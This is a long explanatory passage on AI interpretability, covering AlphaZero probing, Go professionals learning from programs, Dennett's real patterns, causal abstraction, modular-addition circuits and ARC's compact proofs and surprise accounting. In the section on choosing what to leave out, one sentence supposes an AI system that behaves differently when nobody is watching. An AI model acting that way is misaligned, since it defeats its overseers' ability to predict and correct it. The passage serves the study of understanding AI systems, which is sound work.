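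AlphaZero is stronger evidence than Salamon and colleagues had that intelligence is intelligible, because one short method, running on real computers, reached superhuman strength in three games. They also thought that if intelligence was intelligible, people might be able to design transparent systems far above the human level and show that those systems were safe. AlphaZero's designers understand its learning method, but this has not made the trained program transparent, and they still have to investigate it as if someone else had built it.

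One passage in their paper suggests why. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there are limits to how far any general procedure can speed up other computations, and Salamon and colleagues infer that the fastest way to predict the outcome of some processes may be to run them. If AlphaZero's training is such a process, which nobody has shown, no amount of studying the code would reveal how the finished program plays. Even then, people could look for patterns in the network after training.

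### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

That search would be unpromising if AlphaZero's internal workings had nothing in common with human ideas about chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used a method called probing to test whether the two overlap.

The researchers began with concepts that chess programmers had already written formulas for, such as how freely the pieces can move, how safe the king is, or whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). They calculated each concept's value in many positions and recorded the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a position. They then looked for a weighted sum of activations that gives the concept's value.

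For many concepts, such a sum was more accurate than one based on the raw description of the board. The network had therefore calculated something relevant to the concept, although its training included no human games. McGrath and colleagues repeated the test at each layer and at many stages of training to find where and when each concept appeared. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

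In a second training run, the concepts developed very similarly. So the random choices that determine the exact weights seem to have little effect on this part of what the network learns. An explanation of the play may be able to leave out much of the detail in an exact description of the weights.

Probing is seriously limited because it finds correlations rather than causes, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A sum that predicts king safety shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to choose moves. The sums were also imperfect predictors, so the human concept is not quite the same as whatever AlphaZero computes.

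*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from another network, which has 270 million weights and plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but it could also mean that the deeper layers discard information that no longer affects the choice of move.

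### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

To find concepts in AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play its search chose in a position with the lines it rejected. Each candidate concept was a weighted sum of activations, using as few as possible, that was at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected ones. To find advanced concepts, they used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

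Schut and colleagues tested each candidate concept by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this version on some examples and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then rejected 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not express them better than human games did.

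All four players were current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts in three phases. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. No one told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

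| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. That standard error looks too small. The published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, which makes the gain less than three times as large. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears.

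The design also allows other explanations. No comparison group practised on unrelated hard puzzles, so the players may only have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to it. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. They reasonably call the experiment a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles shows what an explanation of AlphaZero's play can look like. The grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved its bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push justified this apparent waste of time because it weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without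 the pawn push, the same sacrifice would lose.

Here a few sentences explain a superhuman decision accurately enough for a player to use. They leave out how AlphaZero found the plan. Because the sacrifice doesn't force checkmate, the reader also has to trust AlphaZero's evaluation that White is better or test it by playing on.

The general concept is harder to explain than the single move. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not exactly clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The experiment also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples.

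### Go professionals after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. It used Leela Zero, a strong Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points a move.

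Go players could study AlphaGo's published games from March 2016, but the quality of their own moves hardly changed over the next year and a half. It improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became publicly available. Players could then enter any position and see the program's estimate of each side's chances and its planned replies to each move. Professionals who were doing military service at the time and had no access to such programs did not improve.

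Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning but not from its actions alone. That may be right, but the open programs also offered unlimited practice, while AlphaGo's published games covered only a small number of positions. The "reasoning" players saw consisted of winning chances and sequences of moves, with no stated principles. Players could request as many of these local explanations as they liked, but they had to work out any general lesson themselves.

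Almost all the improvement came in the first 50 moves, with no visible gain between moves 51 and 140. Players can memorise good replies to opening positions, which recur from game to game, but middle-game positions are nearly always new. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle game may be too complex and varied for anyone to extract new principles from it. This is what we would expect if Go has the long tail of rules that Lillicrap and Kording describe.

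Other studies differ on how much of the improvement comes from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. But a review, *Computers and chess masters*, cites later work by Shin and colleagues in which better decisions were associated with more novel ones, which simple imitation would not produce. It also cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which younger players improved much more than older ones and the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years.

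Go programs are still far stronger than human players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Much of that lead comes from calculating many continuations quickly, rather than from knowledge that people have failed to grasp. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network without the search, so that it chose each move without looking ahead, its rating was only 3,055, well below those of the best professionals. A person can check any one continuation on a board, but there are far too many to check them all.

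## Dennett's patterns and the case for shorter, inexact descriptions

Chess commentators explain AlphaZero's moves by talking about plans, good squares and exposed kings, which leaves out nearly everything the program calculates. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such a description can pick out something real even if it is sometimes wrong. He was defending everyday talk about beliefs and desires, which people use to predict one another even though nobody has found a belief by looking inside a brain.

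### Bars printed with noise

Dennett printed six images, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program filled each row with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars. It also reversed some dots at random, from 1% in image D to 50% in image F, according to notes on Bedau and Humphreys's anthology, which covers the paper.

In 1975 Chaitin defined a series as random if its shortest description is about as long as the series itself. Dennett builds on this definition, saying that data contain a real pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. Image D easily meets Dennett's test, because the sender can use fewer bits by stating the rule for the bars and listing the few exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88.

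With more noise, the exceptions soon become expensive:

| Image | Reversed dots | Bits to list their positions one by one | Bits to identify the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 (1%) | 90 | 70 |
| B | 90 (10%) | 900 | 418 |
| A and C | 225 (25%) | 2,250 | 725 |
| E | 297 (33%) | 2,970 | 818 |
| F | 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 895 |

Identifying one position among 900 takes about ten bits, so at 10% noise a description that lists the exceptions one by one is already as long as the image. As with the million exceptions to the yes/no rule, identifying the whole set at once takes fewer bits. For image F even this saves nothing, because stating the number of exceptions uses up the five bits gained. For image E it saves 82 bits, but the rule for the bars uses some of them, and whether any are left depends on how briefly the chosen language can express that rule. Dennett's test therefore has no definite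 answer for image E, although people can see the bars in it.

Image F raises another difficulty. It looks like noise, but Dennett's computer chose the exceptions with a pseudorandom generator. For a much larger image made the same way, describing the generator and its seed would take far less space than listing the dots. The image would therefore contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition, but one that is useless to anyone who didn't already know the generator.

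Philosophers still disagree about what makes a pattern "real". *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's test, while *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* defends the view that all patterns in data are evidence of structure in the world. For someone who needs an explanation, what a pattern lets them predict matters more than whether it counts as real.

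A description can often leave out the exceptions. "Bars with 25% noise" describes images A and C equally well, though their dots differ. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors when deciding which odds to accept. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but each prediction takes him longer. Both get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the user can put in.

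### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's second example is Conway's Game of Life, where one rule predicts every later state exactly. Each cell in the grid has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off.

People who watch the grid soon start to talk about objects larger than a single cell. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An eater is a shape that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. These descriptions are less reliable than the rule, because stray debris can break a glider or an eater. But designers can build with these objects, and could in principle assemble a general-purpose computer from them. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need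 about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

Such a computer could play chess against itself. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or around 10¹⁸ updates. Someone who knew that the cells were playing chess could instead look at the position and work out White's best move in their head. They would sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may hit the machine. Even when the player is good, Dennett reckons that thinking about its aims usually rules out only 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty.

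The chess description mainly saves time, since the exact description is short but slow to use, like AlphaZero's training code. The chess description also requires a key showing which streams of gliders stand for which moves. Without the key, nobody could work out the chess position from the cells or translate a predicted move back into cells.

### The structure function

Kolmogorov's split between the structural and random parts of a description can be made for every possible length of the structural part. Let a model of a string x be a finite set S of strings that includes x. It takes K(S) bits to specify the set and log₂|S| bits to pick x out of it, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the fewest bits needed to pick out x when the model may take up at most α bits:

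h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }

Suppose a biased coin lands tails 100 times in 1,000 tosses, in no particular order. Leaving aside the constant that depends on the programming language, the figures are roughly as follows:

| What the model states | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the record |
|---|---|---|
| The number of tosses | 10 | 1,000 |
| Also the number of tails | 20 | 464 |
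| Also the results of the first 100 tosses | 67 | 418 |
| The results of all the tosses | 484 | 0 |

Stating the number of tails takes ten bits and shortens the rest of the description by 536. After that, each bit added to the model shortens the rest by only one bit, so the total stays at about 484. The curve bends at 20 bits, and any detail added beyond that point is noise. A gambler betting on the coin's next thousand tosses gains nothing from a model longer than 20 bits.

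If Go has as long a tail of useful rules as Lillicrap and Kording believe, its curve would bend much later, and a reader would keep benefiting from further chapters. Mathematics doesn't guarantee that every system has a useful short account, because some strings have no model that is both good and much shorter than their complete description. No one can compute the curve in general, for the same reason that no one can compute K(x).

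What this method counts as noise can still be important, as with the one secret input that unlocks a door.

### Gas molecules and trained parts

Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of its molecules, and this is the standard example of a successful inexact description. According to Lillicrap and Kording, some neuroscientists argue by analogy that the brain must also have a compact description, at a level somewhere between single cells and behaviour.

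Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy fails for complicated tasks. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They make this point about brains, but much of it applies to trained networks. Swapping two weights in a network will usually change what it computes, while swapping two molecules in a gas leaves the pressure the same.

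This is a good objection to averaging, but there are other ways to get a short description. The chess player in the Game of Life has no interchangeable parts either, since moving one glider could wreck it. It has a short description because its designers arranged the parts to play chess. Dennett expects similar regularities wherever selection favours good design. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although they are not written down anywhere in the bird. Training also selects for what works, so a trained network may contain such regularities.

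Such patterns can be hard to find. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The chip had an orderly, modular design, and Jonas and Kording could observe all of it, but the methods failed to recover how it was organised.

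Lillicrap and Kording's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that no compact model can perform a task whose environment has no compact description, such as recognising everyday objects. This agrees with Suzuki and Wang's result about stored facts. It does not rule out inexact models of narrower abilities, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that such a model might help predict how people move their eyes.

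### Testing a simple model by intervention

A simple model may predict a network's answers without resembling anything that happens inside it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers change part of the network and check whether the answer changes as the model predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

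To test whether a network works this way, researchers first give it two matching pairs, and it answers yes. They then give it an input in which the second pair doesn't match, and record the activations that they think hold the result for that pair. They run the first input again, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones. If they have found the right activations, the network should now answer no. They repeat this with many inputs, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

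In a perfect causal abstraction, it makes no difference whether someone intervenes on the network and then translates the outcome, or translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm:

τ(outcome of the network under intervention i) = outcome of the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. Unlike the probes that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, this test shows whether changing the information affects the answer.

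Geiger and colleagues also construct a tiny network by hand. One unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units are equal only when the inputs match, so their equality translates into "the first pair matches". The translation drops the size of the difference, which the algorithm doesn't use. An abstraction can therefore leave out much of a network's internal detail and still give every answer correctly.

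Researchers can also relax the requirement that the answers agree exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as η-faithful if its output differs from the original's by less than η. An explanation can pass this test without being short, because every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though the paper calls this "not very useful".

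### When any algorithm fits

Trained networks rarely store one result in one group of units. To find the steps of the pairs algorithm in a trained network, researchers had to look at weighted sums of many units, which amounts to rotating the space of activations. Once they allow rotations, they have to decide which other translations to allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes uninformative if it allows every one-to-one translation. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them all apart, that each layer has some state leading to each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues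 give reasons to think these assumptions are roughly true of real networks.

A layer that distinguishes every input contains all the information needed to run the algorithm from scratch. A flexible enough translation can therefore compute the algorithm's intermediate results itself, then choose a network state that gives the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can learn such translations in practice. On the pairs puzzle, one translation reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with the name of the other person in the story. The translations mapped an algorithm for this task almost perfectly onto untrained models that could not do the task.

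The algorithm may fit on one line, but a reader also needs the translation that connects it to the network, and that translation may contain most of the computation. Counting both towards the description length would show that the translation has become the long part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who use probes have long argued over how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy, and have not settled the matter.

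Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation shows how someone could in principle control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't observed. If a child solves the puzzle by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also manage pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. An elaborate translation fitted to the old examples gives no reason to expect this.

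One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. A translation they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. But Geiger and colleagues go too far when they suggest that flexible translations could not be learned. On the pairs puzzle, this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried.

Another response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can mislead too. In its hypothetical example, a language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear translation can combine this neuron and the direction in the network that controls the verb into one variable.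 Overwriting that variable with its value from a sentence about a woman changes both parts, and the verb switches from "is" to "are". The test then seems to show that the model chooses its verbs by gender, although it does not.

Misleading features of this kind also appeared in existing language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Agreement under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

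To find better tests, Méloux and colleagues built ten simulated systems whose correct explanations everyone accepts. They then spoiled either the explanation or the system, and checked which of more than thirty measures could tell valid explanations from invalid ones. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only if they also intervened on the parts that the explanation leaves out. Leaving a part out implies that it is irrelevant, which can be false. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that gives the size of the error instead of a pass or fail, and can need as few as 30 sampled interventions. The measure will be harder to test on large trained networks, because nobody knows their correct explanations in advance.

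### Compression and understanding

Several computer scientists equate understanding with compression, and Chaitin has written that "comprehension is compression". A zip file is a counterexample, since it is shorter than the original file but harder to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore define explanations as the compressions that help people understand.

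Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in the structures it has learned, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Trial division gives the same outputs as a system that finds prime factors quickly, but it doesn't explain that system by the second standard because its intermediate steps are different.

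Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise to new cases. This is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's claim. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true, but this is not evidence that it will succeed. The principle is more modest than it sounds because it covers only methods that generalise, not memorised facts, whose descriptions must be long under Suzuki and Wang's inequality.

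*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) separates compression from understanding more sharply. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing new about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann say that people understand a subject when they have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model lets them predict what they would otherwise have to store separately, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

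Queloz and Beckmann give a social reason why human understanding tends towards a few simple principles. People have to show others, often in a short conversation, that they can be trusted on a subject, and they have to teach what they know. Both are easier if the knowledge is compact. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for people to read.

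If they are right, today's networks may be harder to explain than their tasks require, because their training never rewarded them for being easy to explain. Developers could try to add that reward, but how much accuracy the systems would lose is a separate question.

### Choosing what to leave out

A description can leave out most of a system only if its user knows what the description is for. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that how opaque a system is depends on what a person already knows and wants to know. But they warn that explanations for single purposes don't add up to an understanding of the whole, which they think safety requires. Their example is CLIP, a program that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. An explanation of that one result would only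 need to mention the label. Only a study of the inside of the network, which found units that respond to both pictures and words, showed why labels had this effect and made it predictable in other images.

The user also has to know how often the description fails, and where. Jones can profit from a pattern with many errors because he allows for them in his bets, but an overall error rate would not protect him in every situation. Dennett describes two accounts of a woman called Ella that predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, though only one predicts that she will kill herself. That prediction matters most to anyone close to Ella, and the accounts' average errors don't help anyone choose between them. Inspectors of an AI system would face the same problem if two accounts gave the same predictions for ordinary requests but different ones for what the system would do when nobody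 was watching.

If people want to change a system as well as predict it, the description also has to stay accurate when they intervene. Suppose a lender's program refuses applicants with low incomes, most of whom live in one district. The description "It refuses people from that district" would predict most of its decisions. But an applicant who moved house because of this description would still be refused, whereas a rise in salary might get her the loan. The description would be good enough for a charity deciding where to open an advice centre.

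## Small neural networks whose workings have been explained

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough that a description of it can be checked against every possible input, which nobody can do for a large network. The small network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them and gives the remainder after division by 113, so for 100 and 20 it gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

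The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in today's language models. Based on its published layer sizes, it has about 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the questions. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all the others right. Nanda then examined the weights to find out how it did this.

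### Addition as rotation

On an ordinary clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a dial with 113 marks, and the network does it by turning numbers into angles:

1. It converts a into the sine and cosine of the angle wa, and b into those of wb. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many marks apart consecutive numbers sit on the dial.
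2. It combines these values to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, which takes care of the remainder.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is exactly 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the c with the highest total.

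One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact. But the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

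Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights that encode the input numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers use only five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, as in tests of causal abstraction. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the log loss sharply. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

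That last result is good evidence about how the network succeeds, but it also shows that the description doesn't match the network exactly. The description does the task slightly better because it omits parts of the network that hurt performance. A sum of five waves accounts for about 95% of the variation in the output scores, so someone who wanted the exact scores would still need the weights.

### Three lengths for one network

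There are at least three ways to write down what this network does:

| Description | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| The formula (a+b)%113, at 7 bits a character | 63 |
| A table of all 12,769 answers, at 6.8 bits each | 87,000 |
| The weights, at 8 bits each | 1,800,000 |

The weights take up about twenty times as much space as a list of every answer the network can give, and nearly 30,000 times as much as the formula.

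The formula is a complete explanation if the output is only the number the network gives as its answer. The network's average loss on the questions it did not train on is 0.00000024, which is too low for it to have answered even one of them wrong. But if the output includes the probability of each answer, the formula is only a partial explanation.

The formula also explains only what the network computes. Someone who had only the formula could not guess that the network contains sines and cosines, or predict what would happen if an engineer deleted frequency 35. The four steps and the list of frequencies explain how the network gets its answers. They take up half a page, or roughly 10,000 bits, which is much more than the formula but far less than the table.

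Training made this short description possible without changing the number of weights. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorised, and no known rule gave its answers to unfamiliar questions, so a complete explanation might have had to list them. The wave mechanism developed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, while performance on unfamiliar questions stayed poor. Performance improved only after that, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

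### Different mechanisms for the same sum

Other networks learn the same task differently. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes work that named Nanda's method the Clock and discovered a second one, the Pizza, as well as "a variety of even more complex procedures". In the Pizza method, a network averages the two points on the dial instead of adding their angles. The average's angle is halfway between theirs, so doubling it gives the sum. This works badly when the points are on opposite sides of the dial, because their average is then too close to the centre to give a clear direction.

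Earlier researchers knew that the layer of neurons doubled the angle, but only because they had run it on every input, which amounts to a table and compresses nothing. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer does this in networks that add modulo 59. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the whole area. Calculus gives a short formula for that area, which is proportional to the cosine of the doubled angle. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

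Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the neurons' angles also closely followed the predicted pattern.

They also explained a puzzling result from the network they had studied most closely. The network was averaging points, as in the Pizza mechanism, but the Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula for 98%. The cause was a weaker set of waves at twice each main frequency, which compensates when the two points are on opposite sides. The formula that fit the outputs better therefore described the wrong mechanism, in a kind of network that specialists thought they understood well.

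*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) builds on Nanda and colleagues' work to reverse engineer networks that learn groups, which are collections of operations that can be carried out one after another, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. In the proposed mechanism, a network represents each shuffle by a matrix and multiplies the matrices, much as the addition network combines rotations.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had found no similarities across group tasks, and even networks for modular addition differed widely in how many frequencies they used. It proposes one abstract algorithm behind all the modular-addition versions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses mathematically how the waves emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. These results make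 the account of modular addition deeper and more general, but they concern the same small task.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

One test of an explanation is whether it saves work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy without running it on every input. They trained 151 networks, with different random starting weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

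These networks use a simple mechanism based on attention, the step in which a transformer sets how much each position in the input contributes to the result. In these networks, raising a number by one gives it about 3.4 times as much attention, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies the number that receives the most.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the calculated minimum is correct for any network of the same design. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure includes the computation needed to use an explanation.

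The most obvious proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences of four different numbers that combine them. Still shorter proofs use the whole account of attention and copying. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies in all, and four of them show the pattern:

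| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up bounds | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Checking only the simpler sequences cuts the work by a factor of four million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 weakens the guarantee by 25 points. The methods in the last two rows take about the same work, but one gives a stronger guarantee because it uses the fact that some quantities inside the network hardly depend on one of the inputs. Even 34.9% is far above the 1.6% that guessing would achieve.

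Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. Researchers can therefore grade the explanation by how tight the guarantee is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, regardless of how researchers found them, and cites further work on compact proofs from 2024 and 2025.

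The last column of the table counts the numbers that someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. Even the proofs that use the whole mechanism leave about 8,000 of these numbers, and the network has only about 8,300 weights. The explanation greatly reduces the checking required, but it barely shortens the description of the network.

### Small errors that add up

The guarantees weaken because the explanations leave out small, irregular parts of the network. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each shifting a score up or down by one point. If their directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 10 points. But a proof has to hold in the worst case, so it must allow for a shift of 100 points unless it can be shown that the effects don't all point the same way.

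Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together. The actual combined error was small, but the worst case they could not rule out was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty. They proved upper limits of 48% to 70% on the error for their layer of neurons, at least ten times the actual errors. Any limit below 100% showed that their explanation had captured something about the layer, but the limits don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

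The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, concluded that proofs will not work for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside their paper in 2024, proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, though almost everyone expects it.

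ARC therefore looks for heuristic explanations. These assume that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone points out a connection, and they give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. The estimate may change when someone finds more structure. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) gives a heuristic explanation of a network that finds the largest of several numbers. ARC reports that this explanation's estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved minimums are.

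### Surprise accounting

An estimate that anyone may revise needs some measure of quality, since a clever story can fit almost anything. ARC proposed the following score, in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the explanation's free choices and the coincidences it leaves unexplained. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

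ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input settings. If each output were a fair coin toss, the probability of getting TRUE every time would be 1 in 2^256, a coincidence of 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
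| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

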